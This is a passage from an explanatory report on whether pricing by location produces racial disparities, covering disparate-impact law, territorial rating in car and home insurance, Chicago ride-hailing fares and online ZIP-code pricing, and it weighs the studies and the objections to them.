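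The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) went further on credit with a final rule, published on April 22, 2026, that takes the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorize disparate-impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, effective July 21. It is unclear whether courts will agree, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). No Supreme Court decision like the one in 2015 protects these claims under the credit law.

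The type of loan may now matter more as a result. A borrower could still challenge a mortgage lender's neighborhood cutoff under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home financing, but a borrower with the same complaint about a car loan would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's interpretation.

### Arguments over disparate-impact liability

The executive order rests on the principle that equal treatment under the law "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes", as quoted in Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). On this view, a company that applies the same price rule to everyone has treated them equally and should not have to make up for gaps in wealth that it did not create. This is a serious objection to any law that requires equal results, but a weaker one to the three-step test, under which a company can keep a policy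 with very unequal results if the policy is necessary and nobody can identify a better one.

Opponents also worry that companies will try to avoid lawsuits by making decisions based on race to even out their numbers. The Supreme Court cited this concern in 2015 as a reason to require proof that a specific policy caused the racial gap. The Redfin settlement shows why the concern persists, because the company has to classify its service regions by race to compare their minimum prices. But without that comparison, Redfin could not tell whether buyers with the same budget were getting different service.

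Supporters of disparate-impact claims argue that motives are hard to prove and that harm matters even when it is unintended. Ian Wilder, who directs Long Island Housing Services, one of the groups that sued, told Newsday that companies using algorithms can reinforce existing discrimination "even if they're not discriminating purposefully". A disparate-impact claim makes Redfin explain why it set Detroit's minimum at $700,000. If the law required intent, the groups would have needed evidence of the managers' reasons for choosing that figure, most of which only Redfin would have.

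The most practical objection is that having to justify a minimum price is a burden, because a brokerage cannot be sure in advance which minimum a judge will consider necessary, and its costs and local home prices keep changing. HUD's rules reduced that uncertainty somewhat by setting out what companies would have to prove, so deleting the rules while companies remain liable could leave them less certain than before.

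## Car and home insurance priced by ZIP code

Car and home insurers sell in most neighborhoods, but the same coverage can cost far more at one address than at another. Insurers set premiums partly by where the customer lives, a practice called territorial rating. They argue that crashes, thefts and storms cost them more in some places, so the dispute is mainly over whether higher prices match higher risk.

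ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*, published in April 2017, shaped this dispute. ProPublica and Consumer Reports found that many car insurers in four states charged more in minority neighborhoods than in white ones with similar claims. Insurers and several regulators rejected the method. A similar argument over home insurance followed in July 2026.

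In 1940, Travelers refused to sell car insurance to Thurgood Marshall, later a Supreme Court justice. The company told him this was because he lived in a "congested area", meaning Harlem, and not because he was Black. Marshall concluded that a court case was practically impossible, because insurers usually refused "on some technical ground". Congestion causes crashes, so the company's reason could have been true and still have worked as a proxy for race.

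### From past claims to a premium

An insurer starts pricing a ZIP code with its past claims. If 5 of every 100 cars there have a claim in a year and the average claim costs $5,000, the average loss is $250 per car. Part of that loss is due to the place, such as heavy traffic, and part to the residents, such as how many are young or have had crashes. The Missouri Department of Insurance's *Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* (2018) explains that a territory factor should ideally measure the price difference resulting "solely from moving from Point A to Point B". Insurers use statistical models to remove the effects of personal traits, which they price separately.

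The average for a single ZIP code is often unreliable, because one serious crash can double it in a place with few cars. Actuaries therefore blend a ZIP code's own record with figures for neighboring areas or the whole state. The more claims a ZIP code has, the more weight its own record gets. According to ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*, California requires an insurer to have claims from at least 6,000 accidents in a ZIP code before it can rely on its own figures there. An insurer with fewer must add state data, and if the result is still too sparse, it may group the ZIP code with its neighbors. Some insurers draw these groups with a clustering program, and others do not disclose their method.

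The insurer then divides the smoothed figure by the state average to get a territory factor, and multiplies a base premium by that factor. Other multipliers account for traits such as age and credit. ORCAA, a firm that audits algorithms, found that anyone can look up these multipliers in the rate plans that insurers file in Illinois.

In the invented example below, two ZIP codes have the same average loss. The state average is $200 and the base premium is $400.

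| | Rural ZIP code | City ZIP code |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per car | $250 | $250 |
| Weight on the ZIP code's own record | 25% | 100% |
| Average loss in neighboring ZIP codes | $150 | Not used |
| Smoothed loss | $175 | $250 |
| Territory factor | 0.875 | 1.25 |
| Premium | $350 | $500 |

The city driver pays 43 percent more, although claims in the two ZIP codes were equal. These figures alone cannot show whether that is unfair. If the rural ZIP code's claims were unusually high by chance and its usual loss is about $175, both premiums are right. If its usual loss is $250, its residents are getting a discount that city residents are not.

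### The four-state study

ProPublica asked all 50 states and the District of Columbia for claims data by ZIP code, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied it. The data covered three to five years and combined the claims of nearly all insurers, except in Texas, where it covered about 70 percent of the market.

The reporters compared these claims with price quotes for one imaginary customer. She was a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents or violations, who drove a 2016 Toyota Camry about 13,000 miles a year. They looked only at liability insurance, which pays for injuries and damage a driver causes to others and which most states require.

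For each company, the reporters fitted two curves showing how the premium changed as the average loss rose, one for minority ZIP codes and one for the rest. The curves were splines, which can bend to follow the data. The reporters then compared the average premiums on the two curves in ZIP codes with losses above $250 per car, or $200 in Illinois.

In Illinois and Missouri, the study counted a ZIP code as minority if more than half of its residents were minorities, and in Texas if more than 66 percent were. For California, it used the state's list of 145 "underserved" ZIP codes. Those ZIP codes also have below-median incomes and many uninsured drivers, so the California gaps reflect more than race.

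The table gives the number of companies with gaps above roughly 10 percent and the results for four companies that sold in all four states.

| State | Companies with large gaps | Allstate Indemnity | Geico Indemnity | State Farm Mutual | USAA Casualty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 of 21 | 2% less | 3% more | 6% more | 19% more |
| Illinois | 33 of 34 | 42% more | 22% more | 19% more | 11% more |
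| Missouri | 21 of 25 | 17% more | 27% more | 28% more | 1% less |
| Texas | 9 of 18 | 10% more | 10% more | 6% more | 11% more |

The company counts overstate the number of separate pricing decisions. The eight California companies belong to three groups, Liberty Mutual, Nationwide and USAA, and the four Missouri companies without large gaps are all part of USAA. California's widest gap, 32 percent, was at a Liberty Mutual company.

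In Illinois, the gaps appeared at every level of risk. This is partly because many insurers charged high prices throughout Chicago, whatever the risk in a particular ZIP code, and a third of the state's minority neighborhoods are there. When the reporters compared only ZIP codes within Chicago, eight companies still had gaps above 10 percent. Geico Casualty's gap was just under 10 percent. It quoted the teacher $409 in East Garfield Park, a mostly minority area where insurers had paid out $172 per car, and $338 in mostly white Lake View, where they had paid out $216.

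In California, Missouri and Texas, premiums differed between minority and white ZIP codes only in the riskiest areas. As losses rose, premiums rose in minority ZIP codes but stayed about the same in white ones.

### The insurers' objections

James Lynch, then chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, made the best-known reply in Insurance Journal's *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017). He objected that the reporters had compared one driver's premium with the losses of every driver in the ZIP code. Suppose a high-mileage driver costs an insurer $200 a year and someone who drives half as much costs $100. Everyone in one ZIP code is a high-mileage driver, and everyone in a mostly minority ZIP code drives half as much. An insurer that would charge a high-mileage driver $200 in either ZIP code treats the two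 alike, but that premium equals the average loss in the first and is twice the average loss in the second.

The example is sound, and the reporters' reply, which Carrier Management (2017) printed unedited, does not fully answer it. They said they had repeated the analysis for more than 40 driver profiles and found consistent results, but each time they were still comparing one kind of driver with the average for everybody.

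However, Lynch's objection can explain the gaps only if drivers in minority ZIP codes are safer or drive less than drivers in white ZIP codes with the same average loss. But according to the Missouri Department of Insurance, insurers classed 38 percent of the cars they covered in ZIP codes with minority shares above 80 percent as higher risks, compared with 25 percent where the minority share was below 20 percent. Lower mileage could outweigh this, but Lynch's mileage figures are hypothetical.

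The California Department of Insurance objected to pooling claims across companies. If one insurer's customers in a ZIP code crash more often than other people there, the insurer has good reason to charge them more than the industry average would justify. The reporters answered that such differences were unlikely to produce higher prices for minority areas at so many companies. They could test this only for Nationwide, which had disclosed its own losses in a 2015 California filing. When they used those losses instead of the state's, the gap at Nationwide's Allied subsidiary widened from 14 to 21 percent. This is good evidence against the objection, but it covers only one company in one state. Insurers could settle the matter by publishing their losses by ZIP code, but Lynch told ProPublica that this would give away something valuable.

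Lynch also briefly mentioned sparse data and differences in coverage limits, which may be his strongest points. A ZIP code with few cars can have a high average loss by chance, and an insurer that smooths its figures will not raise prices much there. If many of those ZIP codes are white and rural, premiums in white areas will stay flat as recorded losses rise, as the reporters found in three states. Sparse data would also weaken the link between claims and premiums, and the reporters took the weak link as a sign that prices hardly follow risk.

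Coverage limits can distort the comparison because an insurer pays less for a serious crash if the driver bought only the legal minimum. A neighborhood where many people buy the minimum will therefore look safer than it is. California's claims data included corrections for both problems, and California had the smallest share of companies with large gaps. But it also had the strictest pricing rules, so the better data may not explain the smaller share.

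### What regulators found

California's regulator initially called the study's method "flawed" but later based a new way of checking insurers' filings on it. In September 2017, the regulator made Nationwide and USAA recalculate their rates, according to *California Regulators Require Auto Insurers To Adjust Rates*, a ProPublica article reposted by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. In the smoothing step, Nationwide had made a "procedural error" in grouping neighboring ZIP codes, and USAA had not used the state's latest figures where its own data were sparse. The regulator said the corrections would largely erase the racial gaps at the two companies.

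The department also said its staff had found no "valid legal issues" in the study. Consumers Union (2017), the policy arm of Consumer Reports, urged the department to check whether drivers had overpaid, but it declined. But if correcting the smoothing removed most of the gap at these companies, most of that gap did not reflect risk.

The Missouri Department of Insurance reached the opposite conclusion about its own state, that insurers were not systematically overcharging minority areas. It said ProPublica "got the analysis entirely wrong". The department compared loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Overcharging an area should lower its loss ratio, because insurers keep more of each premium dollar. From 2011 to 2017, the ratio was 62.5 percent in ZIP codes with minority shares below 20 percent and 70.1 percent in those with shares above 80 percent.

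Loss ratios avoid Lynch's main objection because they compare the premiums of all drivers with the claims of all drivers, but they do not prove that minority areas were undercharged. Suppose an insurer spends $120 to run each policy. It needs a premium of $320 in an area with claims of $200 per car, and $400 in an area with claims of $280. The loss ratios are 62.5 and 70 percent, almost the same as Missouri's, and neither area is overcharged. If the insurer overcharged the second area by 20 percent, the premium would be $480 and the loss ratio only 58 percent.

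Insurers therefore seem unlikely to have overcharged Missouri's minority areas by much overall. But a statewide average can hide overcharging by particular companies or of particular customers, such as the careful teacher in ProPublica's insurance quotes. The department also had no data on how insurers decided whom to cover.

According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurance Information Institute*, Lynch later told state legislators that Pinnacle, an actuarial firm his institute had hired, had corrected the study's errors and found that prices reflected risk in both white and nonwhite neighborhoods. Academic studies before 2017 had also disagreed. University of South Carolina researchers found no evidence of racial discrimination in Missouri's car insurance in 1998, while a 2007 University of California study of Los Angeles found that "redlining factors" were associated with higher prices even after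 accounting for risk.

### The case for location pricing and the case against

Risk does vary by place. Insurers paid out $121 per car each year in the tenth of Missouri's territories with the lowest factors, and $291 in the tenth with the highest. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Property Casualty Insurers Issues Statement on Missouri's Auto Insurance Study* (2018), David Snyder of the Property Casualty Insurers Association of America calls pricing by risk the "fairest way" to set premiums.

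A ban on location pricing would not reduce the total cost of claims. Suppose half of a state's drivers live where claims cost $200 per car and half where they cost $300. A single price of $250 would save drivers in the higher-cost areas $50 each and charge drivers in the lower-cost areas $50 more. Some of those paying more would be poor. In Missouri, liability coverage costs less in low-income areas overall because many of them are rural, so poor rural drivers would help pay for city drivers' claims.

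Insurers also have a reason to avoid customers in areas where they cannot charge enough to cover claims. In Missouri, ZIP codes where minorities made up more than 80 percent of residents already had only 1.5 insurance agents per 1,000 residents, compared with 3.6 in ZIP codes where minorities made up less than 20 percent.

A 1972 Illinois law required each company to charge one territorial rate throughout Chicago for bodily injury coverage, after Black insurance brokers protested what they called a "color tax". The law did not apply to property damage coverage, which drivers must also carry. In 2016, Geico's base rate for that coverage was $753 in East Garfield Park and $376 in Lake View. Because companies could still charge Chicago more than the rest of Illinois, the law did not help the city's minority neighborhoods as much as its sponsors had promised.

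One argument against location pricing is that careful drivers pay for their neighbors' crashes and can lower that part of the premium only by moving. Saxena and colleagues argue that many poor families cannot move even with housing vouchers, because landlords often turn away tenants who use them. They would therefore treat a poor family's ZIP code much like the unchangeable traits that discrimination law already protects. The argument is stronger for car insurance than for most products because nearly every state requires drivers to have it. ProPublica estimated that quotes for fuller coverage averaged 11 percent of median household income in mostly minority ZIP codes and 5 percent in mostly white ones.

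Insurers can argue that people do much of their driving near home, so local traffic is part of their own risk. This justifies charging drivers for where they live, but not for their neighbors' bad driving. It is hard to check whether insurers separate the two well enough. The Missouri Department of Insurance tried to estimate the risk of place alone by predicting each ZIP code's claims from its residents' characteristics and attributing the rest to geography. It concluded that any method based only on geographic risk would divide territories along racial lines.

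The department's figures give that conclusion only limited support. A ZIP code's minority share accounted for 70 percent of the variation in insurers' actual territory factors, but only 15 percent of the variation in estimated geographic risk across the department's simulated territories. The estimates may have removed too much geographic variation, because they treated income and similar measures as traits of residents even though these also vary by place. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that actual territory factors follow race more closely than road risk alone would require.

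### Home insurance

Mortgage lenders require home insurance, so its price affects who can afford to buy a home. *Redlined* (Cornelissen, Heller and colleagues, 2026) examined about 216,000 quotes from August 2024 for an identical policy in nearly every US ZIP code. The quotes were for an imaginary 20-year-old house that would cost $350,000 to rebuild and whose owner had average credit. The researchers work for the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups. They classified each ZIP code by its largest racial or ethnic group.

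They then adjusted for the state, expected losses from severe weather, the age and density of housing, and the frequency and size of past claims. The claims figures in the table come from the methods appendix the Consumer Federation of America published with the study.

| Largest group in ZIP code | Average premium | Raw gap | Adjusted gap | Claims per 100 policies a year | Average claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
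| White | $3,184 | | | 5.5 | $18,989 |
| Black | $3,684 | 16% | 10% | 7.9 | $16,176 |
| Hispanic | $4,134 | 30% | 11% | 5.3 | $20,056 |

Multiplying the frequency of claims by their average size gives a rough yearly claims cost per policy of $1,040 in white ZIP codes, $1,280 in Black ones and $1,065 in Hispanic ones. The cost per policy is about 23 percent higher in Black ZIP codes than in white ones, which is more than the raw gap in premiums. In Hispanic ZIP codes it is only about 3 percent higher than in white ones, although premiums were 30 percent higher. These national averages ignore differences between states, and the claims cover only five years, too few to measure the risk of rare hurricanes.

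The adjusted gaps are a better guide, but they depend on incomplete data. Claims figures were missing for 23 percent of ZIP codes, so the researchers used statistical estimates for those areas. Their model also has no measure of fire protection or burglary. The researchers say their method does not prove that race caused the gaps, and they ask the industry what else could explain them.

The gaps vary greatly by state. Michigan had the largest gap for Black ZIP codes, at 74 percent, and Florida had the largest for Hispanic ones, at 58 percent, or $5,014 a year. *Hispanic Neighborhoods in Florida Pay Much Higher Premiums, Consumer Group Says* (Rabb, 2026) reports that Hispanic ZIP codes paid only 4 percent more than white ones in California and 6 percent less in Texas. The Texas result is hard to reconcile with an industry-wide bias against Hispanic areas.

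These state gaps are not adjusted for differences in risk. Many of Florida's Hispanic neighborhoods are in and around Miami, where hurricanes are a serious risk, so Florida's gap alone is weak evidence of bias. Florida's insurance regulator told Rabb that it "refutes the premise" that racial discrimination drives the differences. In Washington State, where Hispanic areas paid 18 percent more, the insurance office was "deeply concerned", according to CNHI's *Homeowners of color pay higher insurance costs*.

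The quotes assume average credit everywhere, so they leave out price differences due to credit scores. The Consumer Federation of America's *Home Insurers Care More About Consumers’ Credit Score than Disaster Risk* (2025) reports that a typical homeowner with a low credit score pays nearly twice the premium of one with a high score. Black and Hispanic consumers have lower scores on average, so the gap in what people pay for similar coverage may be wider than the gap in quotes between ZIP codes.

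Price quotes also don't show whether an insurer discourages people from applying. In 2025, the Maryland Insurance Administration found that Erie Insurance had used undisclosed rewards and penalties for its agents to discourage sales in mostly Black communities, particularly in Baltimore. Cornelissen and colleagues cite the case as evidence that redlining in the older sense continues. The finding is stronger evidence of discrimination than their own price comparison because the regulator examined what the company had told its agents to do.

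### What states allow

Most states ban "unfairly discriminatory" insurance rates, which insurance law defines as price differences that do not reflect expected losses and expenses. A premium that matches risk is therefore legal under these laws even if it correlates closely with race. Disparate impact is a separate test, and Cornelissen and co-authors want states to require home insurers to check their pricing models for it.

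California limits how much location can affect car insurance rates. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, rates have to depend mainly on driving record, miles driven and years of driving experience. Insurers may use the frequency and cost of accidents in the driver's area only as secondary factors, as Consumer Watchdog explains. This limit reduces the effect of an unfair territory factor but does not make the factor accurate, as the errors at Nationwide and USAA showed.

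Michigan banned the use of ZIP codes in car insurance pricing but let insurers keep pricing by territory. The consumer advocate Douglas Heller says in The Markup's *Michigan's Fair and Reasonable Reforms Allowed Car Insurers to Charge More* (2024) that campaigners had used "zip code" only as a metaphor for territorial pricing. The highest rates were still in the neighborhoods with the most Black residents, according to The Markup's *Why Stopping Algorithmic Inequality Requires Taking Race Into Account* (2024). The Markup's reporters did not test whether insurers' past losses justified those rates, and they found no evidence that companies had set them because of race (*How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan*, 2024).

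In Illinois, a bill to ban ZIP codes from insurance pricing failed after the ProPublica study, and a state representative introduced another in 2023. Cornelissen and co-authors propose banning territories the size of a ZIP code or smaller for home insurance. The effect would depend on where insurers drew the larger territories. The price gap between Detroit and its suburbs, for example, would narrow if one territory covered both, but would remain if Detroit had its own.

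Colorado's 2021 law, Senate Bill 169, aims to stop insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms and predictive models that unfairly discriminate. The law created a market for testing whether insurers' models are fair, and AIR (2023), a car insurance newsletter, reported at least three new testing products in 2023.

Insurers do not record their customers' race, so a test for racial differences in premiums has to estimate it. When DISB, the insurance regulator in Washington, D.C., reviewed car premiums, its consultants inferred race from first names, surnames and addresses. DISB looked only at outcomes and did not require detailed information about the companies' models. Its *Report on Market Conduct Examination* found that Black and Hispanic drivers paid more. DISB thought that higher losses linked to systemic problems might be one reason, but did not believe that race itself raised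 a driver's risk.

When premiums depend on address, estimating drivers' race from their addresses can exaggerate the racial gap in prices. A white driver who pays the higher premium in a mostly Black neighborhood may be counted as Black, and a Black driver who pays the lower premium in a mostly white neighborhood may be counted as white.

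## Ride-hailing fares in Chicago

*Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms* (Pandey and Caliskan, 2020) found that ride-hailing trips cost more per mile in Chicago neighborhoods with larger nonwhite populations, but it did not adjust for trip length or traffic speed. A later study measured cost per hour and found the lowest prices in the city's far southern neighborhoods, many of which are mostly Black.

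### How the apps set a fare

Uber and Lyft originally charged a base fare plus a rate per mile and a rate per minute. When riders outnumbered drivers in an area, the company multiplied the fare by a "surge" factor. Schneider, who estimated surge pricing from Chicago data, gives the example of a Rolling Stones concert at Soldier Field. There were 154 pickups nearby at midnight, compared with nine on a typical Wednesday.

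Surge pricing can raise fares in one neighborhood and not another without using any data on who lives in either. If 30 people request rides in each of two neighborhoods, with 30 drivers near the first and 15 near the second, fares are likely to surge only in the second. Drivers might avoid the second neighborhood because trips there pay less, because they fear crime or because they are prejudiced. The companies also influence where drivers go by offering bonuses for working in certain zones. One driver told Pandey and Caliskan that fares surged in low-income areas of Chicago after Uber offered bonuses in other zones, but this is one person's impression.

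Fares per mile vary even without surge pricing. Suppose a company charges a $2 base fare, $1 per mile and 25 cents per minute.

| Trip | Fare | Fare per mile | Fare per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 miles in 32 minutes | $18 | $2.25 | $33.75 |
| 2 miles in 8 minutes | $6 | $3.00 | $45.00 |
| 2 miles in 12 minutes | $7 | $3.50 | $35.00 |
| 2 miles in 8 minutes, with a surge factor of 1.5 | $9 | $4.50 | $67.50 |

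The first three riders pay the same rates, but the third pays 56 percent more per mile than the first. A short trip spreads the base fare over fewer miles, and a slow trip takes more minutes per mile.

Uber has since moved to "upfront" pricing, which lets it price each trip individually. In *Some questions about Uber's "upfront" pricing*, Slee (2024) argues that this algorithmic pricing drove up Chicago fares in 2021.

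### Fares by neighborhood

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to report their trips and fares, and the city publishes the data without identifying riders, drivers or companies. Pandey and Caliskan started with 100.7 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019. They removed shared rides and incomplete records, which left about 68 million. Uber had about 72 percent of the Chicago market, Lyft 27 percent and Via 1 percent, so the results mostly describe Uber.

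The researchers calculated the average fare per mile for trips starting in each census tract, and again for trips ending there. They split the tracts at a threshold, such as 20 percent nonwhite, and compared the average fares on either side. They divided the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how much fares vary between tracts, to get an effect size called Cohen's d. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

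They repeated this across the whole range of thresholds and combined the effect sizes with a random-effects model, a weighted average normally used to pool separate studies. The model gives less weight to thresholds that leave few tracts on one side. Because every comparison reuses the same tracts, the combined figure is weaker evidence than one pooled from many independent studies. To check whether the result could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times with randomly selected tracts.

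In the table, a positive number means that fares were higher, or trips slower, in neighborhoods with a larger share of the group. The researchers subtracted in the opposite order, so the signs in their paper are reversed. An asterisk marks a p-value of 0.05 or more, which is weak evidence of any link.

| Group of residents | Fare per mile, pickups | Fare per mile, drop-offs | Time per mile, drop-offs | Taxi fare per mile, drop-offs |
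|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonwhite | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.31 | −0.07* |
| Below the poverty line | 0.19* | 0.28 | 0.25 | −0.05* |
| Older than 40 | −0.66 | −0.69 | −0.70 | −0.52 |
| High school education or less | −0.24 | −0.15* | −0.08* | −0.41 |
| In homes below the median price | −0.23 | −0.19* | −0.17* | −0.32 |

The combined figures don't show where the racial gap was largest. In one example from the study, tracts that were less than 5 percent nonwhite had fares about 1.1 standard deviations below the rest, but when tracts were split at 60 percent nonwhite, the gap was only about 0.15. Much of the finding therefore reflects low fares in nearly all-white neighborhoods rather than especially high fares in mostly nonwhite ones.

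Fares were also higher where residents were younger and, at least for pickups, better educated and living in more expensive homes. Early news coverage, such as *Uber and Lyft pricing algorithms charge more in non-white areas* (Lu, 2020), reported the opposite for education and home prices. This profile would be unusual for a poor neighborhood but could fit a district near downtown with many young renters. Because the researchers tested each trait separately, their results cannot show whether race still mattered among neighborhoods equally close to downtown.

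### Trip length, traffic and rounding

Slow traffic could explain much of the racial gap. Trips to neighborhoods with more nonwhite residents took longer per mile, and the effect size for time was almost the same as for fares. Pandey and Caliskan acknowledge that trip duration may explain the higher fares, but they did not estimate how much of the gap would remain after adjusting for it. The similar effect sizes do not prove that duration explains the gap, because the slowest tracts and the most expensive ones may not be the same.

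The researchers also did not adjust for the base fare, which could bias the result in either direction. If people in nonwhite neighborhoods take more short trips, the base fare exaggerates the gap. But the researchers suggest that these riders may have to travel farther to reach restaurants, bars and jobs, in which case the base fare would hide part of the gap.

Taxis also charge a base fare, so they offer a partial check on whether trip length explains the gap in ride-hailing fares. Taxi fares per mile were not significantly linked to race or poverty, which is some evidence that trip length alone did not create the gap. But taxi passengers may take different trips, and the researchers discarded about a fifth of the complete taxi records because the fares looked wrong. The highest fare they kept was $17 per mile, so they may have discarded some genuine, very short trips.

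The city rounds fares to the nearest $2.50 and times to the nearest 15 minutes. The $6 and $7 fares in the example above would become $5 and $7.50. These errors should mostly cancel out over thousands of trips, but Pandey and Caliskan mentioned the rounding and did not test its effect. Missing locations are a bigger concern. For rare combinations of place and time, the city gives a larger "community area" instead of the census tract, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). A comparison of tracts would leave out those trips, which are probably most common in neighborhoods with little demand.

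The researchers repeated the analysis with the lowest and highest plausible population shares to check whether errors in the census figures affected the results. The link between race and fares remained for drop-offs, but for pickups it was no longer significant with the lowest estimates.

### Inferring a rider's race from a pickup area

Many people who take rides in a neighborhood do not live there. Jenny Lee, who works for an arts education nonprofit, told Block Club Chicago (2020) that even short rides to schools on the South and West Sides cost $20 to $30, compared with about $12 near her home in Lakeview East. Her work trips count toward the average fares of the neighborhoods she visits, and a South Side resident's ride home from downtown counts as a downtown pickup.

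Suppose 80 percent of a neighborhood's residents are Black, but residents account for only 60 percent of pickups there. Visitors account for the rest, and 20 percent of them are Black. If residents of every race ride equally often, 56 percent of the riders are Black. That assumption is doubtful, because younger and college-educated people use ride-hailing more.

Pandey and Caliskan state that their results describe neighborhoods, not individual riders. The city's data cannot show whether Black riders pay more than white riders for the same trip. Higher fares in a neighborhood would still burden the residents who depend on the service, whatever their race.

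### Later studies of Chicago prices

*Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Ride-Hailing Pricing for Equitable Policy Making* (Saxena, Zhang and Shahabi, 2023) measures ridership and affordability using trips from January to October 2021. It takes the finding that prices are higher in nonwhite and poor neighborhoods from Pandey and Caliskan. The 2024 position paper by Saxena and colleagues nevertheless cites the 2023 study, alongside the earlier one, as evidence for that finding.

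The study compares areas that Chicago's regional planning agency calls "economically disconnected", home to about a third of the city's residents, with the rest of Chicago. The disconnected areas had about a third as many trips on average. The study also estimates consumer surplus, the difference between what riders would have been willing to pay and what they did pay, at an average of $36.76 per trip in disconnected areas and $67.11 elsewhere. These figures are hard to rely on because the study also reports a total surplus of $2.3 million for 5.1 million trips in disconnected areas, which is only 46 cents per trip. A smaller surplus also does not mean a higher price, since people with less money are usually willing to pay less.

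A larger share of trips in disconnected areas took place at low surge levels, which is evidence against surge pricing as the cause of higher fares in poor neighborhoods. However, the city does not publish surge factors, so Saxena and colleagues estimated them. The data also include only completed rides, so if poorer riders refuse surge prices more often, their neighborhoods will appear to have fewer surges than they do.

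*Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns* (Dang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares what passengers paid per hour of driving in different parts of Chicago. In 2019, they paid the least on the Northwest Side, about $55, compared with about $60 in the central area. By 2023, they paid $95 to $98 in the central area and $70 to $73 on the Far Southwest Side. Passengers on the South Side and Far Southeast Side also paid substantially less than those in most of the city.

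This does not directly contradict the earlier study. Slow traffic raises the fare per mile but lowers the fare per hour, as the two unsurged 2-mile trips in the example show. The two studies also covered different years and used areas of different sizes, and neither adjusted for trip length. But the 2023 figures make it harder to claim that fares in Chicago's southern neighborhoods are now high by every measure.

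A better test would predict each fare from the trip's distance and duration, then find where actual fares are higher. Slee's *Chicago Ridehail Charts* does this with trips from one Thursday a month, in data updated in August 2026. The high-price areas it highlights are O'Hare airport, the Loop and the Near North Side, all outside the South Side. The charts do not compare neighborhoods by race, so they cannot rule out a smaller racial gap elsewhere in the city.

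*Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used 81 million ride-hailing trips to model fares, then predicted what 5.8 million taxi trips would have cost on the apps. The study did not find enough evidence to conclude that ride-hailing cost more than taxis. The model's typical error was more than $5 per trip, and the study did not test for differences between neighborhoods.

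The strongest evidence of unequal price changes comes from Chicago's January 2020 increase in its ride-hailing tax. The tax on a solo ride rose from $0.72 to $3.00 for daytime weekday trips to or from downtown, and to $1.25 for other trips. Leccese (2024), in *Taxing Ride-sharing*, compared prices just before and after the change. Prices rose by between $0.91 and $2.44 per ride for trips starting in mostly Black areas, and by between $0.72 and $2.06 for trips starting in mostly white areas. Because he compared the same areas over a short period, lasting differences in trip length or traffic are unlikely to explain the result.

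Prices rose most where people had less access to public transit and, to a lesser extent, cars. A company can pass on more of a tax to customers who have few alternatives. But trips fell only in Black and Hispanic areas, so many riders there found another way to travel or stayed home. The study shows that a tax with no reference to race can raise prices more in Black neighborhoods, though it does not show that fares there were higher before the tax.

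### Waiting times by neighborhood

If drivers are scarce in a neighborhood, riders may wait longer even when the fare is low. CNT's *Is Ridehailing Equitably Available Across Chicago?* tracked waits over nine days in February 2019, using the apps' estimates of how far away the nearest driver was. Apart from the airports, waits were shortest on the North Side and along a train line to O'Hare, and significantly longer on the Far South Side.

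Low pay may be one reason. Dang and colleagues linked trips that were close in time and place to reconstruct the working days of hypothetical drivers. In 2023, the group that worked mostly on the South and Far Southeast Sides brought in the least of the 11 groups, about $27 an hour including an allowance for waiting. The group with the most airport trips brought in $46. Both figures are before the company takes its cut.

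Drivers can also discriminate against individual riders. *Carnegie Mellon Study Finds Ride-Hailing Technology Mitigates Impact of Racial Discrimination* describes an earlier experiment in which drivers canceled on riders with Black-sounding names up to twice as often as on riders with white-sounding names. Yet the first group waited no more than seconds longer. To find out why, Carnegie Mellon researchers simulated rides across Chicago and estimated that at least 3 percent of drivers must discriminate by race to produce those cancellation rates. When one driver cancels, the app can quickly find another, who probably does not discriminate.

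Finding another driver quickly through an app is an improvement on hailing a taxi in the street, where drivers are less likely to stop for Black passengers (Fortune, 2018), but it helps less if few drivers are nearby. Carnegie Mellon University says that the apps reduced the effect of drivers' prejudice on waiting times, while the effect of residential segregation persisted.

### The companies' replies

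Uber said that it "does not condone discrimination" and warned against treating correlation as causation. In a statement to Block Club Chicago, it listed land use, trip purpose and time of day as factors that Pandey and Caliskan might have missed. Lyft gave Lu a similar objection and told Salon that the study was "deeply flawed" and that race played no part in its pricing.

The objection about time of day is fair, and the researchers could have adjusted for it because the city publishes approximate trip times. They could not have adjusted for trip purpose, which is not in the data. They agreed that their findings "cannot provide direct insights on causality". But even if these factors explained a price gap, some residents would still be paying more. If a neighborhood's residents mostly travel at rush hour, they pay more even when rush-hour rates are the same across the city.

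The companies could test their explanation by comparing quotes for trips of the same length, at the same time and in the same traffic. Unlike the city, they have records of what price each person saw, who declined it and how many drivers were nearby. Neither company included such a comparison in its reply.

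## Online prices that depend on the shopper's ZIP code

Outsiders can test an online store's prices more easily than ride-hailing fares, because they can request the same product from thousands of ZIP codes. The Wall Street Journal did this in 2012 with the office-supply chain Staples and found higher prices in areas far from a rival store. Those areas tended to be poorer. In 2015, four Harvard students and then ProPublica tested prices for online tutoring from the Princeton Review, a test-preparation company. Asian Americans were more likely than other people to live where the tutoring cost more. The Journal and ProPublica both thought these effects were unintended.

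### How an audit isolates the ZIP code

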